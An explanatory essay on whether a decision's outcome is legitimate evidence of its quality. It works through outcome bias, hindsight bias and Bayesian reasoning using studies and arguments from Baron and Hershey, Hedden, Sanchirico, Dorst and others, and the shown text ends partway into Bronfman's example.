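# Are outcomes legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision?

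## What is the difference between a good decision and a good result?

People who choose under uncertainty only partly control the result, so a sensible choice can end badly and a reckless one can end well. Anyone who judges the choice afterwards usually knows the result and must decide whether to take it into account. Courts face this question in malpractice suits, as voters do in elections.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students at the University of Pennsylvania a case about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the surgery. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other.

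On those figures the physician chose soundly. The man can expect ten more years in pain without surgery, while surgery gives him a 92% chance of about fifteen years without the pain. That averages 13.8 years (0.92 × 15), even counting the other 8% as zero. Baron and Hershey picked the 8% after pilot tests to make the choice look difficult, and a patient who dreaded surgery could reasonably refuse. Still, about eight in a hundred such patients would die, and the reasoning for operating on them would be the same as for the ninety-two whose operations went well.

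*Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or should have known, at the time. Not knowing the death rate does not excuse a physician who never looked it up. The *outcome*, or result, is what happened after the decision, including the part due to chance. Assessing a choice *ex ante* means judging it as someone who does not yet know the outcome, while assessing it *ex post* means judging it with the outcome known.

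Everyday speech blurs the distinction between a good decision and a good result. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) gives the example of a diner who enjoyed his meal and calls it "a good decision to have the fish". The paper points out that "decision" can mean the process of choosing, which ends before the fish arrives, or the whole episode, which includes how it tasted. The diner makes no mistake if he means the whole episode, but the argument about outcomes concerns the process of choosing.

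### The decision as a bet

The distinction is basic to decision analysis, the discipline that applies probability and the theory of rational choice to practical problems. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, coined the name. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) traces the name to a seminar at General Electric, where a participant asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. People who work on such problems have good reason to want a way to judge a decision before its results are known, since the results of burying nuclear waste may not be known for centuries.

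The psychologist Ward Edwards stated the orthodox view in 1984, in a passage that Baron and Hershey quote: "A decision is therefore a bet". On this view, people should evaluate a decision by its stakes and odds, not its outcome. Edwards called this "a very familiar elementary point". The French theologians Arnauld and Nicole had made it in 1662 in their *Logic, or the Art of Thinking*, where they called judging decisions by events "a weakness and an injustice, often condemned but rarely avoided". They compared critics of unlucky people to astrologers. An astrologer who knows what happened can always find a position of the stars to explain it, and the public can always find some imprudence to explain a man's ruin.

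The last chapter of the *Logic* supplies the better method, which is to weigh each good or evil together with its probability. Ten men each stake one crown, and one of them takes the lot. Every player has one chance in ten of gaining nine crowns and nine chances in ten of losing one:

(1/10 × 9) − (9/10 × 1) = 0

So the game is fair to the nine who lose as well as to the one who wins. A lottery is different because the organiser usually keeps a tenth of the fund, so every ticket, including the winning one, has a negative expected value. The winner therefore made a bad bet in money terms and got a good result.

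### What the decision maker knew and what the evaluator knows

Edwards's rule works well for dice and lotteries, where everybody can see the odds. Outside the casino the evaluator often cannot see what the decision maker saw. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes:

- *Actor information* is what only the decision maker knew when choosing.
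- *Judge information* is what only the evaluator knows when judging. In the cases they study the outcome falls here.
- *Joint information* is what both of them know.

In the bypass story the students read, the 8% and the life expectancies are joint information, the man's death is judge information, and there is no actor information. In a real hospital, the physician does have actor information. He has seen the scans, has some idea how frail the patient is, and knows whether he thought about the case for an hour or for two minutes. The patient's widow knows little of this, and what she does know may come from the physician himself.

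For her, the death is informative. Baron and Hershey, who are often cited as the source of the case against judging by outcomes, say that outcomes may play a proper "indirect role". An evaluator who does not know what probabilities the decision maker was working with may reasonably suppose that an outcome was more probable if it occurred than if it did not. Perhaps this patient's risk was well above 8%, and the physician had scans that showed it. When the evaluator knows only the outcome, Baron and Hershey accept, as a first hypothesis, that a bad outcome came from a badly made decision. Their example, written two years after the loss of Challenger, is space-shuttle accidents. They add that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. That is true, but it is doubtful as a recommendation, because inquiries that follow only failures will miss the reckless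 choices that happened to succeed.

They also say that outcomes are very useful as indirect evidence when the decision maker knew a great deal that the evaluator does not, and even more so when the decision maker has a motive to lie about it. But outcomes are not evidence of what the decision maker wanted. For example, a patient's death doesn't show how the physician weighed five extra years of life against the risk of dying.

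Baron and Hershey also allow that outcomes can inform the next decision. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns from each draw about the proportion of red cards, and can bet better next time. They would learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and replacing each card, because they already know that half the cards are red. Similarly, a hospital that loses three bypass patients in a month might revise its 8% estimate of the death rate without concluding that any of the three operations was a mistake given the figures it had.

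The dispute, then, is about when a result should count and how much. Baron and Hershey (1992) criticised studies of "judgment by outcomes" for failing to establish that such judgement is a bias, since a person who thinks less of a decision after a bad result may be drawing a sound inference. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that because rain wets the street, a wet street means it rained. He also held that psychologists can study judgement by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias, which seems right. His logical objection is weaker. The argument about the street fails as a deduction, because a burst pipe would wet it too, but a wet street does make rain more likely, and the remaining question is how much more likely.

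### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a result should change an evaluator's view of a decision. Suppose a colleague misses a flight, and nobody saw when she left home. From her past trips alone, an evaluator thinks it 80% likely that she left a sensible margin and 20% likely that she left too little. The 80% is the *prior*, meaning the evaluator's probability, before learning the result, that the decision was sound.

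Travellers who leave a sensible margin might still miss 5% of their flights because of accidents on the road, while those who leave barely enough time might miss 25%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an outcome if the decision was sound, divided by its probability if the decision was unsound. For a missed flight, it is 5/25, or one fifth.

Now picture a hundred such trips. Eighty begin with a sensible margin, and four of those end in a missed flight. Twenty begin late, and five of those do. That makes nine missed flights, of which four followed a sound plan. An evaluator who learns only that the colleague missed her flight should therefore put the probability that she planned soundly at 4/9, or about 44%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after learning the result. The same sum is quicker in odds, where one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

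4 to 1 × 1/5 = 4 to 5

The evaluator was fairly confident that she had planned well and is now slightly inclined to think she had not. That is a large change, but the evaluator is still far from certain. If she had missed the flight because the police had closed every road to the airport, careful and careless travellers would have missed it alike. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the probability that she had planned well would stay at 80%.

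The *Logic* describes this kind of reasoning, without the formula, a century before Bayes. Two notaries have signed a contract, and somebody suspects that it was backdated. Of a thousand such contracts, 999 are honestly dated, so a reader who knows nothing else should believe the date on this one. Learning that the notaries have bad reputations is not enough to make him call the date false, but proof that the man who supposedly lent twenty thousand crowns had less than a hundred in cash at the time would be. Arnauld and Nicole did not apply this method to judging decisions, but it can be used that way, which is slightly at odds with their blanket condemnation of people who judge decisions by their outcomes.

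### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and resulting

*Outcome bias* means letting the outcome change a judgement of decision quality by more than its value as evidence allows. If the missed flight justifies lowering an evaluator's confidence that the decision was good from 80% to 44%, then lowering it to 10% shows bias. Baron and Hershey stress that an experimenter therefore cannot demonstrate the bias merely by showing that people take results into account. They gave their student subjects everything relevant that the decision maker knew, so the outcome should not have changed the ratings at all. The students still rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

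*Hindsight bias* is a different error from outcome bias, though the two often occur together. It means seeing an event as more predictable after it happened than it was before. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who, in August 2008, thought Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president, but decided after the November election that the chance in August had been at least 80%. Outcome bias distorts the evaluation of a decision or the person who made it, rather than an estimate of probability. After a fatal operation, an evaluator with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while one with outcome bias thinks worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon.

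A bad result can lower an evaluator's opinion of a decision in two ways. He may come to feel that a physician's 8% risk must really have been 30%, and condemn the physician for running a 30% risk. Or he may accept the 8% figure and condemn the physician anyway, which is the direct effect that Baron and Hershey set out to isolate. Blank and colleagues tried to separate the two effects outside the laboratory. About two weeks after the 2012 Olympics, they asked 282 people in Britain and Germany how well the London Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London was. People who thought the Games more successful rated the decision higher, as did people who thought success more foreseeable, but foreseeability did not explain the link between perceived success and the decision's rating. This supports treating the two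 effects as distinct. It does not show that the respondents were biased, because they had not seen the committee's deliberations and could reasonably take a successful Games as some sign of a careful choice.

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment on hindsight bias. He told people how a story had ended and asked them to estimate the probability that others, who did not know the ending, would give it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those others actually gave. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of repeated studies, lists only one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. But hindsight bias has much other support, and Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

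They also offer a rule for separating useful hindsight from harmful hindsight. Later knowledge is useful for guiding present treatment and future plans, but it may mislead people who use it to judge someone who could not have had it. In their example, a physician who has a recent X-ray showing an obvious tumour testifies that a colleague should have spotted it on an earlier film that looks normal to the naked eye. The rule is good as long as the earlier film survives and others can examine it. If the hospital had lost the film, the size of the tumour a year later would be at least weak evidence of what the film had shown.

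The crudest form of the mistake is to judge a decision by its result alone. Poker players call this *resulting*, a term that *Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018) brought to a wide readership. Annie Duke, a poker champion who became a business consultant, learned it from more experienced players, who warned her not to change her strategy just because a few hands had gone badly.

Her main example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Seattle were four points behind with 26 seconds left and the ball one yard from the line. Everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to have a player run with it. He called for a pass, New England intercepted it, and the next day's headlines called it the worst play call in the game's history. Over the previous fifteen seasons, opponents had intercepted about 2% of passes thrown from that position, and a pass that fell to the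 ground would have left Seattle time for two more attempts. The low interception rate doesn't prove the call was right, because that also depends on the odds for a run, but few of Carroll's critics considered the odds at all.

Duke finds the same habit in people judging themselves. She asks executives to describe their best and worst decisions of the past year, and says every one she has met describes their best and worst results instead. One chief executive named firing his company's president as his worst decision, because two replacements had failed and sales were falling. When Duke asked how he had decided, he said he had compared the company with its competitors, hired a coach for the president, and considered splitting the job in two. The other executives in the room agreed that this was a reasonable decision with a bad result. They could question him directly, but they had to rely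 on his own account of how careful he had been.

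## How can a result reveal the quality of a decision nobody can inspect?

The executives in Duke's story could ask their colleague how he had decided to fire his company's president. His shareholders could not ask, so they had to form their view of his judgement from the dismissal, two replacements who failed and a fall in sales.

Bayes' rule gives them a way to do it. Write S for a sound decision, U for an unsound one and R for the result, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

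P(S | R) / P(U | R) = P(S) / P(U) × P(R | S) / P(R | U)

This is the general form of the odds calculation from the missed flight, in which posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. It comes from writing Bayes' rule once for S and once for U, then dividing the first by the second. The overall probability of the result, P(R), appears in both and cancels, so the evaluator doesn't need to calculate it.

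Suppose a shareholder puts the probability that the dismissal was sound at 0.70. She thinks sound dismissals succeed with probability 0.8. Unsound ones succeed with probability 0.5, because a chief executive who fires someone on a whim may still end up with a better president. This dismissal failed, which happens with probability 0.2 after a sound decision and 0.5 after an unsound one:

0.70/0.30 × 0.2/0.5 = 2.33 × 0.4 = 0.93

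Odds of 0.93 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.93/1.93, or about 0.48. If the dismissal had succeeded, the sum would have been:

0.70/0.30 × 0.8/0.5 = 2.33 × 1.6 = 3.73

That is a probability of 3.73/4.73, or about 0.79. A count of a hundred such dismissals gives the same answers:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Unsound decision | 15 | 15 | 30 |
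| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

Of the 29 failures, 14 followed sound decisions (48%). Of the 71 successes, 56 did (79%).

Failure lowers the shareholder's confidence in the chief executive by 22 points, while success would have raised it by only 9, because success was likelier and so less surprising. Failure happens 29 times in a hundred and success 71 times, so the changes balance exactly on average. They have to, because an evaluator who expected the result to lower her opinion on average should have lowered it already. Someone who marks executives down for failures must therefore also mark them up for successes, or she will on average think worse of them than her evidence allows.

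The inference depends entirely on the difference between 0.8 and 0.5. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* (2016) makes the same point for lawyers without the algebra, arguing that an outcome is probative to the extent that it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's.

### What the evaluator cannot see

An evaluator may not know several things about a decision, and a result is better evidence about some of them than others.

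The decision maker may have had facts that the evaluator lacks. Mitchell and Kalb gave nurses descriptions of poor nursing, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others no harm followed. Knowing the outcome changed the nurses' estimates of how probable it had been. Discussing this experiment, Baron and Hershey point out that the change could be a proper inference as well as hindsight bias. A nurse on the ward would have known how alert the patient was and how well she slept, and a fall is some evidence that the patient needed the railing up.

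An observer may know the facts behind a decision but not the reasoning. Two investors can read the same accounts, and one can mistake a debt for an asset. Someone who sees only that both bought the shares can't tell which one made the mistake. If people who misread accounts lose money more often, a loss raises the probability that the investor misread them.

It is harder to infer from a result which options the decision maker considered, because the evaluator sees only the outcome of the chosen option. After a bad outcome, people readily think that a wider search would have found a better option, or that the decision maker should have gathered more information. Baron and Hershey observe that these arguments are equally true after a good outcome, and that a bad outcome may only make them more noticeable. They are right when the evaluator knows how wide the search was, but an evaluator who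 doesn't know can still treat a failure as weak evidence of a narrow search, provided that people who consider more options tend to find better ones.

An outcome can also be evidence of how careful the decision maker was. A physician who never looked up the death rate for an operation may know no more about it than the patient's widow does, and so have no private facts for the death to reveal. The death still counts against him, because a physician who had looked up the rate might have declined to operate. Hershey and Baron included such cases in their 1992 article when they wrote that whenever the decision maker "has, or ought to have" more information than the evaluator, "outcome can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of decision quality". The outcome was a misleading indicator for the 14 sound dismissals that failed.

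Their condition is necessary for the inference in most cases but not quite sufficient. A physician always knows things about a patient that the widow's lawyer does not, but most of them have no bearing on whether to operate. The two likelihoods differ only if the extra information would change the choice and the choice affects the chance of a good result.

### A true hypothesis as evidence about earlier evidence

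The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion without starting from decisions at all. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, considers someone who must judge how strongly another person's evidence supported some hypothesis H, for example that a train would derail on a certain stretch of track. Write ES(H) for the degree, between 0 and 1, to which that person's evidence supported H, and t for some threshold of strong support. Hedden counts the evaluator as showing hindsight bias if:

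P(ES(H) > t | H) > P(ES(H) > t)

Once the evaluator knows that the train derailed, she thinks it more likely that the evidence strongly supported a derailment. Hedden also gives a version in terms of averages, in which the evaluator's expected value for ES(H) is higher given H. He argues that a rational person will often satisfy both conditions.

Hedden's first argument concerns an evaluator who has not seen all the evidence. If evidence consists only of truths, she can conclude after a derailment that the railway company's evidence did not logically rule one out. If she also assumes that a body of evidence picked at random is more likely to support truths than falsehoods, the derailment gives her a reason to think the company's evidence supported expecting one. Hedden considers this assumption far more plausible than the assumption that the world is orderly or predictable, and he warns that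 denying it leads towards general scepticism.

Suppose the company's file on the track supported a derailment either to degree 0.30 (an alarming file) or to degree 0.02 (a reassuring one), and the evaluator thinks the two equally likely. Suppose the files are also reliable, so that 30% of tracks with alarming files have a derailment and 2% of tracks with reassuring files do. Among a hundred tracks of each kind there will be 32 derailments, 30 of them on tracks with alarming files. When the evaluator learns of a derailment, she should therefore raise her probability that the file was alarming from 50% to about 94%. Her expected value for ES(H) rises from 0.16 to about 0.28.

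Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a short proof of the general result, which they say none of the colleagues they asked knew. Alice has a prior probability p for some hypothesis and will soon receive a signal that moves her to a posterior q. Carroll already knows that the hypothesis is true, but he does not know what signal Alice will get. By Bayes' rule, Carroll's probability that Alice ends up at q is q/p times Alice's own probability of ending up there. Carroll therefore considers every posterior above p more likely than Alice does, and every posterior below p less likely. They agree only if the signal carries no information about the hypothesis. In the railway example, the company is Alice and the evaluator is Carroll. The alarming file has q = 0.30 and the prior is p = 0.16, so the evaluator's probability that the company gets that file is 0.30/0.16 × 50%, which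 is 94%, as before.

They also warn that Carroll must know only that the hypothesis is true, and nothing more specific. Their counterexample is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to a railway. Suppose three outcomes were equally likely: no derailment, a derailment caused by worn track, and a derailment caused by a falling boulder. An inspector would have sent the company an alarming report with probability 3/8 in the first case, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Before hearing anything, the evaluator puts the chance of an alarming report at 13/24, or 54%. News of a derailment raises it to 62.5%. If she then hears that a boulder caused the derailment, the chance drops to 50%, below where it started. So an evaluator who learns only that the train derailed, when she could find out why, may adjust her estimate in the wrong direction.

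Hedden's assumption can also fail in particular cases. He says that if an evil demon were planting misleading evidence, learning that a hypothesis is true should make the evaluator *less* confident that the earlier evidence supported it. The same can happen if a contractor forges clean inspection reports for the worst stretches of track. A derailment is then a sign that the company's file looked reassuring.

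The experimenters in the studies Hedden criticises told participants a lot about the evidence. In the railway study, Hastie and colleagues supplied expert testimony on what causes derailments, a federal safety board's declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against it. Hedden replies that a long-serving railway employee would have made many observations that no short briefing can convey. This seems right about real railways. But unless the participants imagined the case as a real one, it applies less clearly to an invented company, whose employees observed nothing beyond what the experimenters wrote.

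Hedden's inequality concerns what the evidence supported, so it cannot show by itself that a decision was unsound. An evaluator also needs to know what was at stake and what else the decision maker could have done. A surgeon's evidence may have strongly supported the hypothesis that the patient would die, and operating may still have been right because the patient was sure to die without surgery. Hedden claims that people are often right to make the adjustment, but he accepts that they can overdo it or make it to protect their self-esteem.

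### One's own forecast and somebody else's

Chris Sanchirico, who teaches law and economics at the University of Pennsylvania, had made much the same argument sixteen years earlier in *Finding Error* (2003). The paper begins by separating two things that psychologists call hindsight bias. In some experiments people say what they would have thought before learning the outcome, and in others they say what another person knew or should have known.

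Sanchirico regards the use of outcomes to reconstruct one's own past estimate as plainly irrational. The question is what one would have thought without the information, so using the information defeats the purpose. Judging somebody else is different. There he thinks the outcome is proper evidence on two conditions:

- The other person may have been in a position to know how likely the event was.
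- That person may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew.

He first imagines an evaluator who is certain that a manufacturer was omniscient. For that evaluator, an accident would prove that the manufacturer had known it was coming. Real manufacturers are not omniscient, but one that designed and tested a product probably understood something about its dangers. So an accident should somewhat influence what the evaluator thinks the manufacturer knew.

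Even an honest decision maker may be unable to say what she saw, because she has forgotten it or never put it into words. Sanchirico cites Kelman, Fallas and Folger, who argued that no written problem about a police search, and perhaps no courtroom testimony, can list all the "soft" signs that made the officer suspicious.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst disagrees with Sanchirico about people's own past estimates. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* (Dorst 2024) begins with a case that Sanchirico would accept. A reader guesses that Dorst's brother is 60% confident that Dorst likes broccoli. Dorst then reveals that he does. The reader should raise her guess to perhaps 80% or 90%, since the brother probably knew.

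The condition behind this is exact. Let X be somebody's probability for an event e, and let 1ₑ equal 1 if e happens and 0 if it does not. The definition of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, gives:

Cov(X, 1ₑ) = P(e) × [E(X | e) − E(X)]

So learning that e happened raises the evaluator's estimate of X exactly when she thinks the covariance between X and the truth of e is positive. This condition can replace Hedden's assumption about misleading evidence. It also covers the dishonest contractor, because his forgeries make the covariance negative.

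Dorst then lets X be the evaluator's own earlier probability. People are often unsure how confident they were about something like an election. If they trust their own judgement at all, they should think their earlier opinion leaned towards the truth. Learning what happened should then raise their estimate of how strongly they had expected it.

Several readers objected in the comments. One imagined asking a forecaster in 2022 for his probabilities for the next presidential election, then asking him after later events what those probabilities had been. He should repeat the numbers he gave, because adjusting them in light of what happened would make his record look better than it was. Dorst answered that a stated number may not capture a person's real opinion exactly, while another reader denied that there is any real opinion behind the number.

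The objectors are right about scoring forecasters, because the written number is what one wants to score. But most people do not write their forecasts down. Baron and Hershey note that the decision maker and the evaluator may be the same person at different times, and someone trying to recall what she thought five years ago faces much the same problem as she would in judging a stranger. She was in a position to know, but can no longer fully say what she knew. By Sanchirico's two conditions, the outcome should then be of some use to her. It is still dangerous evidence, since people have an obvious motive to remember having been right.

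### Does the chain from outcome to knowledge hold?

Sanchirico's argument about other people has two steps. An evaluator who hears that a microwave oven exploded should raise her estimate of how dangerous the design was, just as she would think a horse faster after it won a race. That should also make her think it more likely that the manufacturer believed the design was dangerous, because the manufacturer was well placed to find out. Sanchirico concludes, by what he calls transitivity, that the explosion is evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

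In a chain like this, the first fact can support the second, and the second the third, without the first supporting the third. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (2012) gives an example with playing cards. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that a card is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to zero.

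The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proved in 2003 that a chain holds if its middle term *screens off* the first term from the last. Let x be the explosion, y the claim that the design was dangerous, and z the claim that the manufacturer thought so. Shogenji's condition, as Roche states it, is:

P(z | x and y) = P(z | y), and P(z | x and not-y) = P(z | not-y)

So once the evaluator knows whether the design was dangerous, hearing about the explosion makes no further difference to what she thinks the manufacturer believed. The card example breaks the condition, because someone who already knows that a card is red still learns a great deal from hearing that it is a heart. Where the condition holds, some algebra gives the size of the effect:

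P(z | x) − P(z) = [P(z | y) − P(z)] × [P(y | x) − P(y)] / [1 − P(y)]

Each link makes one of the factors in the numerator positive, so the whole expression is positive and the explosion is evidence that the manufacturer knew. Roche shows that a weaker condition is enough. For someone who already knows whether the design was dangerous, the explosion may add to the evidence that the manufacturer knew, as long as it never counts against it.

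The experiment Sanchirico proposes at the end of his paper satisfies Shogenji's condition, though he states no such condition himself. The experimenter fills one urn with 75 red balls and 25 black and another with 25 red and 75 black, then picks one by tossing a coin. He draws a ball from the chosen urn, shows it only to Group 1, and puts it back. Group 2 knows that Group 1 saw a ball but doesn't know its colour. The experimenter then draws a second ball, which is red, and shows it to everyone. What should Group 2 now think about the first ball?

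Before the public draw, Group 2 should think red and black equally likely. The red ball raises the probability that the urn is the mostly red one from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance that Group 1's ball was red is then:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Anyone who privately saw a red ball would have thought it 75% likely that the urn was the mostly red one. Group 2 should now think it 62.5% likely that Group 1 held that opinion, up from 50%. The formula for chains gives the same increase, since 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125. In Sanchirico's comparison, the public ball stands for the microwave that exploded in a customer's flat, and the private ball stands for what happened to such microwaves in the manufacturer's laboratory.

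The public ball shifts Group 2's belief about the urn by 25 points and its belief about what Group 1 saw by half as much. A real evaluator will usually be less sure than Group 2 of how the decision maker's information relates to the facts, and so can infer less from the result about what that information was.

The chain holds in the experiment because both draws depend only on the urn, and Group 1's beliefs can't affect the second draw. But manufacturers can act on their beliefs. Suppose there are 800 designs, 400 of which are dangerous before any safeguards are added. The makers of 300 of the dangerous designs suspect a danger, and so do the makers of 100 of the safe ones. Every maker who suspects a danger adds a safeguard. Dangerous designs without a safeguard have accidents 40% of the time, and all other designs 5%.

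| | Designs | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, maker suspected it | 300 | 15 |
| Dangerous, maker did not | 100 | 40 |
| Safe, maker suspected a danger | 100 | 5 |
| Safe, maker did not | 300 | 15 |

Both of Sanchirico's links hold here. An accident raises the probability that the design was dangerous from 50% to 73% (55 of 75 accidents). Among makers of dangerous designs, 75% suspected a danger, compared with 50% of all makers. Yet an accident lowers the probability that the maker suspected a danger from 50% to 27% (20 of 75). The condition fails because, among dangerous designs, accidents happen mostly to makers who suspected nothing.

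In this example, the accident is still evidence of a fault, but not the fault Sanchirico had in mind. Only 100 of the 800 makers overlooked a real danger, but they account for 40 of the 75 accidents. An evaluator who hears of an accident should therefore think it less likely that the maker knew of the danger, and much more likely that he missed a danger most makers in his position noticed. If he should have noticed it, missing it counts against the quality of his decision.

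### When the result adds nothing

Sanchirico describes the outcome as a proxy for what the decision maker knew. He says the proxy would have no further value if the evaluator could learn all of that another way. This is another example of screening off, and it follows from the definition of decision quality.

Let K be a full description of the decision at the time: what the decision maker knew or should have known, the options, and how she reasoned. Decision quality depends on nothing else, so K settles whether the decision was sound. An evaluator who knows K, and assesses it correctly, therefore gives soundness a probability of either 1 or 0 before hearing the result. No result that was possible on K can change that:

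P(S | K and R) = P(S | K)

A shareholder who knows only that the dismissal failed has to ask how many of the 29 failures in the table of a hundred dismissals were sound decisions. If she has read the chief executive's papers, questioned him and correctly concluded that he decided soundly, she knows that his case belongs in the top row, where all 70 decisions are sound, including the 14 that failed. Sound decisions still succeed more often than unsound ones, but she no longer needs the success rate to judge this one.

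Few evaluators get that far, and a partial inspection only reduces the weight of the result. Suppose the papers raise the shareholder's probability that the decision was sound from 0.70 to 0.95 and give her no reason to revise the two success rates. A failure then multiplies odds of 19 to 1 by 0.4, which gives 7.6 to 1, or a probability of about 0.88. The failure lowers her probability by about 7 percentage points, compared with 22 when she started from 0.70.

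Screening off may be incomplete even in a laboratory. Sanchirico doubts that Baron and Hershey gave their students all the relevant information the decision maker had. The students who judged physicians had the statistics, but they could have imagined that the physician also knew things about this patient or had learned something relevant in medical training. Baron and Hershey anticipated some of this by including cases in which the patient made the choice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students still rated patients' decisions about half a point higher when the operation succeeded. A physician's private expertise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, although a patient also knows things about his own health that no questionnaire includes.

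Another of their experiments used bets on cards drawn from one of two decks, so the person betting could not have had extra information about a patient. Sanchirico objects that many of the students apparently did not understand the probability theory behind the bets. They could have supposed that the person betting understood it better, in which case it was reasonable to give some weight to who won. These students had all the facts and lacked only the ability to assess them, which is the situation Hedden's second argument addresses.

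## Does the result still count when the evaluator has all the evidence?

A full record of a decision makes the result redundant only if the evaluator can correctly judge what the record supports. A juror may have every document that the railway company had and still not know how strongly those documents pointed to a derailment. Hedden's second argument is that the derailment is then evidence about how strongly they did.

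He starts with logic, where this is easiest to see. A mathematician has some true premises and knows that they entail either H or its opposite. She can't work out which, because the problem is so hard that solving it would merit a Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics. If she then learns from someone else that H is true, she should conclude that the premises entail H. She already had all the evidence, but she didn't know what followed from it.

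### The forgotten formula

Hedden's statistical case has numbers. An evaluator has raw data on exposure to a chemical and diagnoses of a rare cancer. He tries to run a regression, a standard way of estimating how one thing depends on others, but he took his statistics course years ago and can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. He trusts each version at 0.5, so his own probability that a particular exposed person will get the cancer is:

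0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5

The person does get the cancer. Hedden says only that the evaluator should become more confident that 0.999 was the right answer. Bayes' rule supplies the amount:

(0.5 × 0.999) / 0.5 = 0.999

His confidence in that version rises from 50% to 99.9%. His average estimate of how strongly the original data supported cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.998, although the data have not changed.

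The change is so large because the two versions differ so much. If their figures had been 0.10 and 0.06, the diagnosis would have raised his confidence in the higher figure only from 50% to 62.5%. With Hedden's numbers, even an evaluator who began 99% sure of the 0.001 version should end up 91% sure that it was wrong. The diagnosis would teach an evaluator nothing about which version was right only if he had no doubt at all to begin with.

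The evaluator could look up the formula, which is a better guide than the diagnosis to what the data supported. Once he had done so, the diagnosis would have no further bearing on that question. But some questions about what evidence supports have no textbook answer. Scientists, for example, want hypotheses that are simple and fit the data, and they often have to trade some of one for the other. Hedden suggests that if the true hypothesis turns out to be the one favored by a preference for simplicity, this is some evidence that simplicity deserved more weight. The juror in the railway case has a similar problem, because she has no formula for weighing the federal safety board's declaration against the company's appeal.

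### The symmetry proof

Philosophers use the term *higher-order evidence* for information about what one's evidence supports. In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman describes a beginner at weather forecasting who can't interpret her own data. She sends it to a more skilled colleague, who replies that it supports being confident of rain. The colleague has no extra data, but the beginner should now be more confident of rain.

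Hedden's proof starts from that concession, which he says most theorists make. Let A be the claim that the data strongly support rain, and B the claim that it will rain. If learning A should make the beginner more confident of B, then:

P(B | A) > P(B)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as:

P(A and B) / P(A) > P(B)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) and dividing by P(B) gives:

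P(A and B) / P(B) > P(A)

The left side is now P(A | B). So if the colleague's opinion of the data is a reason to expect rain, rain is a reason to think the data supported that expectation. The two effects are also equal in proportion, so if learning A would make rain 1.5 times as probable, learning that it rained makes A 1.5 times as probable.

The proof also answers Lipshitz's complaint about affirming the consequent. If A makes B more probable, it follows mathematically that B makes A more probable, provided that neither has a probability of zero.

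Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, extend the argument well beyond hindsight. In their example, somebody finds wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office. She is unsure how strongly they support the idea that he carves wood there, since he might have brought them in on his boots. If she then learns that he does carve there, she should become more confident that the shavings had strongly supported it all along. Hedden and Dorst make two substantial assumptions:

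- People should usually be unsure exactly how confident their evidence ought to make them.
- A claim is usually more likely to be true if the evidence supports it above some threshold than if it doesn't.

They acknowledge that some philosophers, whom they call extreme "level-splitters", may reject the second assumption. These philosophers think a person's opinion about what her evidence supports usually doesn't affect what she should believe about the world. Their position is consistent but hard to accept, because the beginner would have to ignore her colleague's reading of the data.

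Several philosophers have argued that Bayesian rules break down when people receive higher-order evidence. Hedden and Dorst point out that if nearly all evidence is higher-order, the rules would break down nearly everywhere, which they find implausible. Elmitt (2026) replied in a conference talk that this problem comes from conflating two kinds of higher-order evidence. Once people distinguish them, she argues, they can accept Hedden and Dorst's observation that nearly all evidence is higher-order without accepting widespread violations of the Bayesian rules. Her reply therefore doesn't undermine the argument about hindsight, which depends only on that observation.

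### Misleading evidence and unfair criticism

Bronfman defends much the same conclusion as Hedden, and he stipulates that the evaluator knows for certain what the evidence was, which removes any doubt about hidden facts. In his main case, a fictional basketball star must choose between staying in Cleveland and moving to Miami. A fan has read everything about salaries, media markets, the player's loyalty to his home town and tensions in his team. She is fairly confident that all this made Cleveland more likely, but he chooses Miami.

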